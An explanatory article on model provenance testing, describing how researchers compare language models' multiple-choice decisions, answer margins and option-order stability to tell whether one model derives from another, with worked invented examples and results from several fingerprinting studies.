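# Testing whether one language model derives from another by comparing their decisions

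## The question, and what a decision region is

Model provenance testing aims to establish whether one machine-learning model derives from another. In a typical case involving language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, a company trains a model at great expense and publishes it under a licence. Some months later, another firm starts selling a service whose answers seem oddly familiar, and says that it trained its own model from scratch. The company suspects that the service runs a modified copy, but it cannot inspect the firm's servers. Like any customer, it can only send the service questions and read the replies.

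*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes this scenario and the incentive behind it. Training a large model from scratch costs millions of dollars, and adapting a finished one costs orders of magnitude less. Licences often restrict commercial use, modification or redistribution, so a firm that hides where its model came from escapes those terms. Auditors also need to know whether one model derives from another, but for a different reason. If a security review finds a backdoor in a widely used base model, an organisation has to find every model it runs that descends from it, and withdraw, retrain or harden each one. A false alarm can start a lawsuit against an innocent developer or make a team scrap a sound model, while a miss leaves the licence breach or the backdoor in place.

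A version of the problem became public in March 2026, when the coding tool Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that a developer noticed an internal model identifier containing "kimi" in the service's responses, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees with the discovery. Nobody found the connection by testing the model's behaviour. Moonshot confirmed an authorised commercial arrangement, so Cursor had failed to disclose the model's origin but had not stolen it. Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, reported that two committees of the US House of Representatives had written to Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and to the lodging company Airbnb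 about their use of Chinese models. In November the committees' chairmen called for a ban on such models in federal systems, but Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they conceded the extent of their use is hard to track. A government buyer under such a ban would have the auditor's problem, and could not count on a leaked identifier to solve it.

### How one model comes out of another

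A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results gives the probability that each token comes next. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits. A token whose logit is 4 higher than another's is about 55 times as likely. The software running the model picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

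Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, which makes it good at continuing a passage. Further training of this pretrained model on instructions and suitable responses produces an instruction-tuned model, which can answer questions. Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers set by training) can make a descendant in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on data for some task or field, and it can be light or very heavy. For example, a Cursor employee said the Kimi base accounted for roughly a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains to specialise the model with little computing. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, and quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model takes up less memory.

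Distillation, which means training a model on text that another model has produced, is less straightforward. Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the US Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models without permission. A distilled model can have two kinds of ancestor, the model whose weights it started from and the "teacher" whose text it was trained on. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), the fullest published account of testing by comparing decisions, sorts models into families by the first kind, so its benchmark places a Mistral model that learned from a DeepSeek teacher among the Mistrals. OpenAI's complaint concerns the second kind, so a test's success on this benchmark does not show that it can settle such a complaint.

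Two models can receive quite different inputs when a tester types the same question to both. A pretrained model usually gets the bare text. Software for a chat model first wraps the user's message in a chat template, which adds markers showing who is speaking and sometimes a default opening instruction. For example, the template for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models inserts a sentence giving the model's name and maker.

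The tester has black-box access to the service, which means sending it text and reading its replies without seeing the weights, logits or training data. A developer can prepare for such a test with a watermark, a deliberate signal trained into the model that the developer can later look for in a copy. But a watermark cannot be added to a model that has already been released, and it can harm the model. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) cites a case in which embedding just 20 marked images in an image classifier lowered its accuracy by half a percent. Fingerprinting does not change the model. The tester lists peculiarities that the finished model already has and checks whether the suspect shares them. Comparing decisions is a form of fingerprinting.

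### Regions in an image classifier

Fingerprinting by decisions began with image classifiers, where it is easy to picture. Suppose a classifier labels every possible animal photograph as a cat, dog or fox. It divides the space of all such photographs into three regions, with a boundary wherever the label changes. A second developer then independently trains a classifier on the same labels with different pictures. The two classifiers will agree on nearly every photograph, and both will label an ordinary labrador a dog. They will disagree on some ambiguous pictures, such as one of an orange Pomeranian with pricked ears standing in snow, which the first labels a fox and the second a dog.

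That error is an unintended by-product of one training run, which makes it useful. If somebody compresses the first classifier to fit on a phone, its boundaries will shift slightly, but it will probably still label the Pomeranian a fox. One shared mistake like this could be a coincidence, but thirty would be hard to explain without copying.

Cao and colleagues turned this into a procedure. Their method starts from the owner's classifier and searches for images close to a boundary but not on it. The smallest modification to the classifier would change the label of an image exactly on the boundary, while any competent classifier, copied or not, would give the same label to an image deep inside a region. The owner then submits the chosen images to the suspect's public interface and counts matching labels. If most match, the suspect is potentially a pirated copy. The trial covered three standard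 image collections, with copies modified by two variants each of fine-tuning, retraining and compression, and dozens of unrelated classifiers. The method flagged the modified copies but not the unrelated classifiers, using only the suspect's labels and not its confidence scores.

### Why free text breaks the idea

The classifier test works because both models choose from the same short list of labels, which language models don't have. Asked for the capital of Australia, a language model may reply "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", or "It's Canberra, though many people guess Sydney". These replies give the same answer, but a program that compares strings of characters will count three different outputs. If every distinct text were its own label, there would be a huge number of regions, and two models' outputs would rarely fall in the same one. Comparing only the first word can cause the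 opposite error, because "It's Canberra" and "It's Sydney" would count as the same output.

A tester can still compare raw text. Nikolić and colleagues send both models thousands of short prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation, and record how often the first tokens of the two replies match. But a chat template or an added instruction can change the first word of a reply without changing the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this method and three other fingerprinting methods, giving the pretrained source models bare text while most of the suspects received prompts in chat templates. All four methods did little or no better than guessing. When every model received bare text, the first-token method ranked related models above unrelated ones almost perfectly, so the difference in format had hidden the resemblance.

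### The repair

Zhang and colleagues restore the missing list by hand. The tester fixes a finite set of decisions, numbered 1 to *C*, before asking anything. Let *q* be a question and o_M(q) the text that model *M* produces in reply. An extraction rule, *g*, reads the question and the reply together and returns one decision. The decision of model *M* on question *q* is then

h_M(q) = g(q, o_M(q)),

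and the decision region for decision *d* is the set of all questions on which the model makes that decision:

R_d = { q : h_M(q) = d }.

The rule needs the question as well as the reply because a reply such as "the second one" can't be interpreted without the list of options. Some replies, such as refusals, contain no decision. The rule marks these invalid, and the question then falls in none of that model's regions.

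Here is an invented case with three questions and two models. Each question offers four options, so *C* is 4.

| Question and options | Source's reply | Decision | Suspect's reply | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1. Which planet has the shortest day? (1) Mars (2) Saturn (3) Jupiter (4) Neptune | "Jupiter." | 3 | "That would be Jupiter, which turns in under ten hours." | 3 |
| q2. Counting overseas territories, which country has the most time zones? (1) Russia (2) France (3) China (4) Canada | "Russia, with eleven." | 1 | "France, because of its territories." | 2 |
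| q3. Which element did chemists isolate first? (1) Oxygen (2) Phosphorus (3) Neon (4) Chlorine | "Option 3." | 3 | "The earliest of these was neon." | 3 |

For the source, region R_3 contains q1 and q3, and R_1 contains q2. For the suspect, R_3 also contains q1 and q3, but R_2 contains q2. The decisions therefore agree on two of the three questions, even though no two replies in any row share their wording. The agreement on q3 is much stronger evidence of derivation than the agreement on q1. Jupiter is the right answer to q1, and any decent model will give it. Neon is a strange answer to q3, because the right answer, phosphorus, was discovered more than two centuries earlier.

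The word "region" is slightly misleading here, because the inputs in a region need not be similar. In the animal classifier, the fox region holds pictures that look somewhat alike, but in a multiple-choice test, R_3 holds every question for which the model chose the third option, and those questions may have nothing else in common. The test depends on how the two models' decisions match, question by question. The notation h_M(q) is also somewhat idealised, because it treats each model as having a single answer. A service that draws its tokens at random may answer the same question differently another time, so in practice a tester has to ask repeatedly and count the answers.

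As a first check of whether real models show this resemblance, Zhang and colleagues drew 40 questions at random from MMLU, a public collection of four-option exam questions, and took Qwen-2.5-7B as the source. Its own instruction-tuned version made the same decision on 32 of the 40, and an unrelated model, Qwen3-1.7B, did so on 21. The gap is in the expected direction, but it comes from only one related pair and one unrelated pair. The unrelated model is also much smaller, so some of its disagreement may come from weaker ability rather than separate descent. The check also relied on probabilities read directly from every model, which a tester facing a closed service would not have. Because even the unrelated model agreed with the source on more than half the questions, a count of agreements is evidence of descent only if the tester knows how many to expect from unrelated models.

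### What exactly a test of this kind tests

Zhang and colleagues call two models related if they are the same underlying model or are linked by derivation, regardless of the instructions or settings each runs under. They count all other pairs as unrelated, however similar the models are. For example, three of the seven families in their benchmark are Qwen models of different generations or sizes, with similar designs and training recipes, but a pair drawn from two of those families counts as unrelated.

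The test checks whether two models belong to the same family, but it can't tell which came first. The benchmark pairs each source with the seven other members of its family and labels all 98 of these pairs positive. In seven of them, the source is an instruction-tuned model and the suspect is the pretrained model it descends from. Nikolić and colleagues ask whether one model derives from the other, but the similarity they compute is the same whichever model the tester puts first. A high score also can't identify the direct parent. The suspect might descend from the source or from a cousin of the source, or both might come from a third model that anyone can download. A merged model has several parents. If the company in the opening example built its own model from somebody else's open release, a rival that started from the same release could score highly without having used the company's work.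 The tester has to establish the direction from release dates, licences and training records.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the tester can see the source's next-token logits, which is reasonable when the tester owns the model or can download it. The logits let the tester measure how firm each of the source's decisions is before sending the suspect any questions. They assume that the tester can only send text to the suspect and read the text it returns. They also assume that the suspect's operator may know how the method works in general but does not know the particular questions and has not altered the service to defeat them. The method of Nikolić and colleagues needs only replies from both models.

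## Turning free-form answers into a fixed set of decisions

The list of decisions has to be coarse enough to ignore changes in phrasing, but fine enough that unrelated models don't often agree by chance. According to Zhang and colleagues, any procedure that maps open-ended replies to a finite list can work, including constrained answer formats, categories of meaning and behavioural tests that a program checks. They tested Stemma only on multiple-choice questions, so the results are evidence for that format alone. Other groups have built tests on the first word of a reply or on one-word answers to trivial requests.

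### What can count as a decision

Multiple-choice questions come with their options, so the tester doesn't have to invent categories, and every model gets the same ones. Public exam collections supply thousands of questions with the correct answers marked, which helps the tester find the source's peculiar mistakes. A reply can be a single letter, which is easy to collect. But the tester sees the model only in an exam-like setting, where some models respond more to the letters than to the options beside them, and weak models may give no usable answer.

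Sorting replies by meaning would let the tester ask more ordinary questions. *LLMmap* (2024), which presents a method for identifying the model behind a service, reports that of five fine-tuned versions of a Llama model, UltraMedical had moved furthest from the original. Its developers had trained it on medical data. It still refused prompts such as "What is the size of your training dataset?", but it worded its refusals differently. A tester comparing wording would see a change, but one sorting replies into refusals and answers would not.

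A tester can assign such categories with keyword rules or with a second language model as a judge. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces learned behaviour back to training data, includes the instructions for a judge that labels refusals. The judge receives the user's query and the first 30 tokens of the reply, and must return either "refusal" or "compliance". A partial refusal counts as a refusal. A reply that starts by refusing and then helps anyway counts as compliance, but the judge will often miss the help because it sees only 30 tokens, so the instructions ask for whichever label is more likely. In a provenance test that used this rule, the judge's errors would affect the decisions recorded for both models.

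No published test of derivation appears to sort longer replies in this way, whether into refusals and answers or into clusters of equivalent meaning. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses refusal to trace ancestry, but it relies on a model's internal activations. It takes the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts as a direction, then compares the directions of two models. This matched all 76 derived models tested to the right base family, which suggests that derived models inherit something about how their base model refuses. However, a tester who can only read replies cannot compute the direction, and the refusals themselves may carry much less information, since most safety-trained models refuse the same blatant requests. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) handles longer replies,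 but it measures the distance in meaning between two responses and does not assign either to a category.

Operators can also easily alter refusals. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists refusal policies, prompt filtering and differences in system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) among the things that disturb behavioural fingerprints. Putting a content filter in front of an unmodified copy would change many of the copy's recorded decisions.

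A programmatic check gives a less ambiguous result for a long reply. The tester might ask for a function that converts dates to Roman numerals, run the code on twenty inputs, and record a pass or a fail. Nobody has to interpret the text, and two very different programs get the same mark if both work. But pass and fail are the only two decisions, and they depend heavily on the model's ability. If two unrelated models each pass 90% of the tasks and fail independently, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the tasks on average. Recording which inputs the code got wrong would distinguish programs that fail on different inputs, but it would also make the list of possible decisions longer.

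First-word tests, such as that of Nikolić and colleagues, need no list of options, because the model's vocabulary supplies the categories. Almost any text can serve as a prompt and almost every reply yields a decision, but a chat template can easily distort the result. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes LLMPrint, which narrows the choice to two words per prompt. It searches for a string of text that brings out the source's preference between the two, then queries the suspect repeatedly and records which word comes first more often. Each prompt yields one bit, and an unrelated model with arbitrary preferences will match about half of the bits. Zhang and colleagues estimated that running the full search for their comparison would take more than 240 GPU-days, and used a reduced version.

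Requests for a random number or a favourite colour have no right answer, so a model's ability affects its answers much less. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) sent 165 commercially served models ten such requests in four languages, repeating each one 15 or 30 times. Asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100, GPT-4o mostly chose among 42, 37 and 57, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. The paper's extraction rule strips punctuation and capitals, converts Arabic and Chinese numerals, and maps colour words in all four languages to common codes. The rule extracted a valid answer from 97.6% of replies overall, but from only 60.6% for one model that often replied in sentences.

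The fingerprint in that study is the whole distribution of a model's answers to each request. A model's nearest neighbour by this measure belonged to the same documented family in 59.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% by chance. Further training can overwrite the signal. For example, one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. These answers seem better suited to checking whether a service runs the model it advertises than to finding a model's ancestor.

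*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) also turns free-form text into a fixed set of symbols. It asks a model for a long random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the reply into zeros and ones, querying again if there are fewer than 100 usable symbols. The result is meant to change with the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens), the system prompt and the quantisation, because a regulator needs to know whether a service still behaves as it did when it was audited. A provenance tester should avoid this sensitivity, because a test for ancestry should give the same result when any of the three changes.

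### From a reply to an option

Before putting any fingerprint questions to a model, Stemma selects a prompt template that the model can answer readably, a step Zhang and colleagues call calibration. They wrote six templates for presenting a question and its options. The plainest prints them and ends with "Answer:", while the stricter ones demand a single option label and no explanation. Each model, source or suspect, gets 100 questions from the validation part of MMLU, while the fingerprint questions come from another part. The tester discards any template under which one letter makes up more than 70% of the predictions, then picks the remaining template that produces the most readable answers and uses it for every later query to that model. If templates tie, the tester uses the one earlier in the list.

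Calibrating a suspect this way takes 600 queries, compared with 160 for the test itself. After calibration, two models may receive the same question and options in differently worded templates. Their decisions remain comparable as long as the wording doesn't push a model from one option to another. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of changing the questions, the number of questions and the background models, but they did not run Stemma without calibration, so their results don't show how much this step contributes. They also do not say what a tester should do with a model that fails all six templates.

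The suspect may reply with at most 16 tokens, and a pattern-matching rule then looks for an option label in the text. A reply without one is invalid and counts as a disagreement with the source. The Stemma paper only outlines this rule, but *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) details a comparable one for the same kind of question. Under that rule, a reply counts as a given letter if it begins with that letter, perhaps after "Answer:", a parenthesis or bold markers, and doesn't go on to negate or hedge it. It also counts if its first line contains "the answer is" and the letter, or an equivalent. A reply that names several letters is treated as unreadable.

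For the source, Stemma takes whichever of the four letters scores highest as the next token, instead of using a written answer. This always produces a decision, even on questions where the source would have refused or rambled if it had written freely.

Models can favour particular letters, so Stemma asks a four-option question four times, shifting each option by one place each time, and converts each chosen letter back to the option it stood for. The table reuses the invented question about which element chemists isolated first, where the source wrongly chose neon, and adds a suspect and a model that always answers A.

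| Order | A | B | C | D | Source | Suspect's reply | Model that always answers A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oxygen | Phosphorus | Neon | Chlorine | C: neon | "C": neon | A: oxygen |
| 2 | Chlorine | Oxygen | Phosphorus | Neon | D: neon | "D. Neon": neon | A: chlorine |
| 3 | Neon | Chlorine | Oxygen | Phosphorus | A: neon | "The answer is A": neon | A: neon |
| 4 | Phosphorus | Neon | Chlorine | Oxygen | C: chlorine | "To answer this, we should first recall when chemists isolated each of these four elements": invalid | A: phosphorus |

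The source picks neon in three orders out of four, so neon is recorded as its decision by vote. The tester compares each of the suspect's four replies with that decision. Three match and the unfinished one doesn't, which gives 0.75 for this question. The model that always answers A matches once and scores 0.25. Any model that always gives the same letter gets that score on every question, because each option appears once under each letter. This score depends on comparing replies with the source's voted decision. If the tester compared the two models' letters order by order, two models that always answered A would agree every time.

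Reordering the options changes the meaning of an option such as "both A and B", because the letters then refer to different answers. Ali found 23 questions with such options among 500 from MMLU. Removing them did not change the study's main counts, but a tester can easily drop them in advance.

### How strong letter preferences are

Ali put those 500 questions to 24 models from ten families, in all four orders. In the original order, Llama-3.2-1B answered A in 81% of its replies. It was accurate when the right answer was A and did worse than random guessing otherwise. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D in 58% of its replies, and SmolLM2-1.7B did so in 56%. No other model gave any one letter in more than 35% of its replies. The three strongly biased models have 1.7 billion parameters or fewer, so the problem may be rare in the larger models that firms sell access to.

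If these shares held under Stemma's templates, the cut-off of 0.7 would flag Llama-3.2-1B but not the other two. Those two come from different companies, but a shared letter preference could make them look related. If Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B picked letters at the rates Ali measured, regardless of the question, they would choose the same letter about 37% of the time, against 25% for two models with no preference. Asking each question with the options in four orders removes this excess agreement from the score, which a single order would not do.

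Ali investigated why language models tend to get the same questions right or wrong. After overall skill, the strongest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the content of the question, and most of that pattern depended on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali's remedy, which is stricter than Stemma's vote, counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all four orders of the answer options. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing this. A provenance tester could likewise accept a decision only when it is the same in every order, but would have fewer questions left to use.

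### How extraction goes wrong

The simplest failure is a reply that stops before it reaches the answer. Ali measured a severe case on arithmetic word problems, where Qwen2.5-7B reasons at length before giving its result. With a limit of 256 tokens, 55% of its replies ended too early and its accuracy was 51.0%. With 1,024 tokens, its accuracy was 90.3%. Comparing the cut-off replies would mostly measure the length of the model's preamble. In a provenance test, this failure appears as a run of invalid replies that all look like the start of an explanation and become valid when the tester raises the limit.

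Services that reason before they answer make this worse, because the reasoning can use up the limit without appearing in the reply. Bruckner also allowed 16 tokens and asked each service to turn reasoning off, but 0.76% of the responses, from 14 combinations of model and provider, still included reasoning. Other services used 40 to 60 tokens for each visible one-word answer without showing any reasoning. Bruckner excluded both kinds, along with every model whose reasoning users cannot turn off. A provenance tester has less freedom to exclude a suspect model. Allowing more tokens would recover an answer, but the suspect would reach it after reasoning, while the source's recorded decision came from the scores of a single next token. That difference alone could make two runs of the same model disagree.

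When a tester reads decisions from the source's scores, a label that matches more than one token can give the wrong result. A tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, may treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens. Suppose the source gives "A" a probability of 0.20 and the spaced version 0.25, while "B" gets 0.30 and its spaced version 0.05. "B" is the most likely single token, but the model will answer A more often, with a total probability of 0.45 against 0.35 for B. Stemma therefore adds up the probabilities of all tokens that display as the same letter. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, checked the tokenisers of 34 models and found that all of them store the unspaced letters A to D as separate single tokens, so at least these basic labels are safe to use. A tester who suspects this problem can have the source write its answers as text and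 check whether they match the decisions taken from its scores.

A weak model may not produce a usable answer under any template. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes models can handle multiple-choice questions and give stable answers. Invalid replies count as disagreements, so they can only lower a suspect's score. This can cause the test to miss a real descendant, particularly one damaged by heavy compression, but it cannot make an unrelated model look related. Dividing by only the readable replies would remove that protection, since a suspect with five readable replies could score 100% by matching on all five.

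Even a small rate of unreadable replies can affect many questions. In Ali's data, only 1.3% of the 48,000 replies were unreadable, but 217 of the 500 questions had at least one from some model in some order. The rate also varied across models, with Mistral-7B v0.2 giving an unreadable reply 12.4% of the time in the original order. A tester should therefore publish each model's rate of unreadable replies next to its agreement score. A low score is evidence that the suspect decides differently from the source when few replies are unreadable, but when many are, it may mean only that the extraction failed.

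### One choice or a score for every option

So far a decision has been a single option, which researchers call a hard decision. A soft decision keeps a score for each option, usually the probability the model gives it. A hard decision doesn't distinguish a model that was nearly certain from one that was nearly undecided between two options. Suppose three models give these probabilities to the four elements.

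| | Oxygen | Phosphorus | Neon | Chlorine | Hard decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Neon |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.05 | Phosphorus |
| Unrelated model | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 | Neon |

A test based on hard decisions would match the source with the unrelated model instead of its copy. Zhang and colleagues measure soft similarity as 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between two rows. The copy then scores 0.92 and the unrelated model 0.65, so the copy correctly ranks as closer to the source. On the 40 random questions in their first check, the related pair scored 0.75 and the unrelated pair 0.56.

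Zeng and colleagues give the most direct comparison of the two kinds. They put 971 four-option questions to 34 models, each in its original form and with 13 small edits, such as an extra space or "Select" in place of "Choose". Twenty-two of the models had a documented parent, and the task was to pick that parent from 19 candidates. Counting matching letters ranked the right parent first for 14 of the 22 models. Their own method, BReF, uses the shifts that each edit causes in the four options' probabilities, and it identified the right parent for all 22.

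Only part of that gain comes from soft decisions, because BReF also chooses 25 questions afresh for each pair of models. When Zeng and colleagues compared the logarithms of the probabilities on all the questions, they found 19 parents. The probabilities alone therefore probably account for about five of the eight extra successes, on a sample of only 22. The letter-matching baseline also didn't select questions for unusual answers, the step that Stemma depends on. Option order remains a problem with soft decisions. When the team rearranged the options and translated the probabilities back, BReF found between 18 and 20 parents, and every additional error was in the Qwen family, where the candidates resemble one another most.

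Soft decisions require probabilities that a text-only service does not return. BReF needs four per input, for 13,594 inputs per model. A tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but the estimates are rough. For an option the model picks half the time, the standard error is about 13 percentage points after 15 replies and 5 after 100. The counts also depend on the temperature the operator has set. At temperature zero the model gives its most probable answer every time, so repeating the question reveals nothing more. Stemma therefore uses soft scores only for the source and hard decisions for the suspect. Asking each question in four orders restores a little of the lost detail, because the suspect can match the source's decision from zero to four times.

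## Choosing questions the source answers consistently

A fingerprint is useful only if the source's descendants still give its answers after fine-tuning, compression or a change of settings. Stemma uses the source's own behaviour to predict which answers will last, without first trying the questions on known descendants. The tester takes 3,000 random questions from MMLU's test set, puts each to the source in all four option orders, and measures the stability and margin of the source's decision.

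### Stability and margin

Stability is the share of orders in which the source picks the option recorded as its decision, h_S(q):

s(q) = (orders in which the source picks h_S(q)) / (all orders).

The margin measures how strongly the source prefers that option. In each order, the tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability the source gives to h_S(q) and subtracts the logarithm for the strongest other option. The average of these differences is

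r(q) = average over orders of [log p(h_S(q)) − log p(strongest rival)].

A difference of 0 is a tie, and a difference of 1 means the option is about 2.7 times as likely as its rival. The difference is negative in any order where the source prefers another option.

In the invented question about which element chemists isolated first, the source picked neon in three orders and chlorine in the fourth. The source's probabilities might give these margins.

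| Order | Source's pick | Neon's strongest rival | Neon's margin | Neon's odds against that rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neon | Phosphorus | 1.2 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 2 | Neon | Phosphorus | 0.8 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 3 | Neon | Phosphorus | 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 4 | Chlorine | Chlorine | −0.3 | 0.7 to 1 |

Three picks out of four give s = 0.75, and the average margin is r = (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.3) / 4 = 0.55. Stemma keeps a question only if s is above 0.5 and r is at least 0, so this one passes both cut-offs. With four orders, the first cut-off requires at least three picks out of four.

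Choosing questions by stability alone or average margin alone would let in bad ones. If the source picks the same option in all four orders, with margins of 0.05, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.08, its stability is a perfect 1. But the option is only about 6% more likely than its rival, so light fine-tuning could put the rival ahead. If the margins are instead 3.0, 2.5, −0.2 and −0.3, their average of 1.25 looks firm, but the source picked the option in only two orders, so even an exact copy would match the recorded decision only half the time.

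The stability cut-off removes questions on which the source follows a letter instead of an option, but it would keep about 20% of questions on which the source's four picks were effectively random, because the source would still choose some option at least three times. The margin cut-off is even more lenient. When the source picks the same option in every order, none of the four margins can be negative, so their average can't be either. The cut-off can therefore remove only questions with a stability of 0.75, and only when the negative margin in one order is larger than the other three margins combined.

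The margin matters more in the ranking that follows. Zhang and colleagues convert each surviving question's margin into standard deviations above or below the average survivor, capped at 2 in either direction so that a few extreme margins don't dominate. They then subtract half of a similar figure for how often the background model makes the same decision. The 40 questions with the highest scores form the fingerprint. The score doesn't include stability, so the neon question, with one dissenting order and a margin of 0.55, would rank above a question that the source answered the same way four times with a margin of 0.5, if the background model agreed equally often on both. This probably does little harm, because an option with a very large average margin seldom loses in any order.

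A large margin protects a decision because a modification must close the gap between the source's option and its rival to change the answer. If the modification raises or lowers each option's logit by at most ε, the gap can narrow by at most 2ε, so the decision survives if the margin was larger than that. Neon's margin of 0.5 in the third order can withstand any change that moves every logit by less than 0.25. Zhang and colleagues don't report how far fine-tuning or compression moves the logits of real descendants, so a tester can rank questions by margin but can't say what margin is enough.

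Even an unmodified copy answers inconsistently when its margins are small. Stemma's main benchmark sampled the suspects' answers at a temperature of 0.7, which in effect multiplies every margin by about 1.4. If each option competed only with its strongest rival, an exact copy would choose neon in about 67% of its replies across the four orders. It would choose the option with the four thin margins about 52% of the time, and an option with a margin of 3 in every order more than 98% of the time.

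### The case for staying near a boundary

Earlier fingerprinting methods use inputs with small margins. IPGuard, Cao and colleagues' method for image classifiers, picks two labels and alters an image until the second label's logit exceeds the first's by a set amount, *k*, and no other label scores higher than the first. Like Stemma's margin, *k* is the gap between the top choice and the runner-up. IPGuard keeps this gap moderate so that its fingerprints stay distinctive, whereas Stemma ranks the largest gaps highest.

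Cao and colleagues tested this by varying *k* and scoring each setting by how well it caught copies and cleared unrelated classifiers across all possible thresholds. As *k* grew, the score generally rose, because the labels survived more modification, and then fell, because unrelated classifiers began to give the same labels. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the score had not begun to fall by *k* = 200. At large *k*, aiming for the label the classifier ranked lowest generally worked better than aiming for a random one. This suggests that the images were distinctive partly because their labels were odd, and not only because they lay close to a boundary.

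Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, worked out the trade-off mathematically. Their method starts from an image that independently trained classifiers all label correctly with confidence, and finds the smallest change, δ, that makes the owner's classifier switch labels. It then stretches that change by a factor τ, which must satisfy

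1 + 2ε / (c‖δ‖) < τ < m / (2L‖δ‖).

The left side keeps modified copies on the new label. Here ε is the most that a modification moves any logit, and *c* is how fast the new label's lead grows past the boundary, so the image must go far enough for that lead to exceed 2ε. The right side keeps unrelated classifiers on the original label, where *m* is their smallest lead for that label at the starting image and *L* limits how fast their scores can change as the image moves. If ‖δ‖ = 1, c = 4, ε = 0.5, m = 6 and L = 2, then τ must lie between 1.25 and 1.5. If heavier fine-tuning raises ε to 1.2, the lower limit becomes 1.6 and no value of τ works. Yang and colleagues discard images that have no valid τ. They estimate ε, *m* and *L* from small pools of copies and unrelated models, using quantiles because the worst cases might leave no usable images.

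LLMPrint applies the boundary idea to language models. Each prompt consists of the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and 20 further tokens, which a search program adjusts. The program looks for a prompt that makes the source slightly more likely to reply with one chosen word, such as "lion", than with another, such as "tiger". Such a prompt lies close to the boundary between the two words. The search also pushes the first word's probability above that of all words outside the pair combined, which keeps the prompt far from every other word's region. Otherwise a small modification to the model could make a third word the most likely, and the comparison between "lion" and "tiger" would be of little use.

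*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* reports the same trade-off as IPGuard. When the search put very little weight on keeping the two words close, the prompts landed far from the boundary and false positives rose. When it put too much weight on closeness, the method missed more descendants. Replacing LLMPrint's search formula with IPGuard's detected no descendants, which the paper attributes to the lack of a robustness term. IPGuard's original formula keeps other labels below the chosen pair, but it checks only the strongest of them. That may be enough for ten labels, but in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, each of the others can be unlikely while together they leave little probability for the pair.

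### When the boundary moves

A probe close to a boundary fails if the boundary moves past it. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) shows how far a boundary can move in model extraction, which copies a classifier by training a new model on the original's answers. For images exactly on the original's boundary, the copies gave one label a clear lead over the next, so those images were far from the copies' boundaries.

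Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *United We Stand, Divided We Fall*, replace single images with chains of images. Their method, ADV-TRA, starts from an ordinary image and alters it step by step towards another label, taking smaller steps as it nears the boundary. Once the label changes, it repeats the step sizes in reverse order, so the chain extends to both sides of the boundary. It then links chains that run between different pairs of labels. If fine-tuning shifts a boundary slightly, only the images next to it change label. The tester counts a linked chain as a match if the suspect's labels differ from the source's on fewer than half of its images.

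At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated classifiers, ADV-TRA caught every copy on two collections of small images and 88% on ImageNet. IPGuard caught 30% and 43% on the small-image collections and 27% on ImageNet. IPGuard did much worse here than in its own trial, probably partly because Xu and colleagues included harsher changes, such as retraining the classifier on deliberately altered images. Their result supports spreading probes over a range of distances instead of placing them all near a boundary, but they didn't test placing them all far away. Each chain also takes many queries, while IPGuard needs only one per image.

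Nobody appears to have built such chains for language models. Small changes to a photograph's pixels can move it gradually from one label to another, but changing a word in an exam question can turn it into a different question. The nearest equivalent would be a fingerprint that deliberately includes questions with small, medium and large margins.

An auditor can also use the boundary between facts that a model recalls reliably and facts that it doesn't. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this boundary to check whether a reseller's service runs the model it advertises. The genuine model proposes obscure numerical facts, and the auditor asks it about each fact again under varied prompts or settings. A fact stays in the fingerprint only if every reply gives a matching value, whether or not the value is correct. The auditor may also drop facts for which a cheaper model gives the same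 value.

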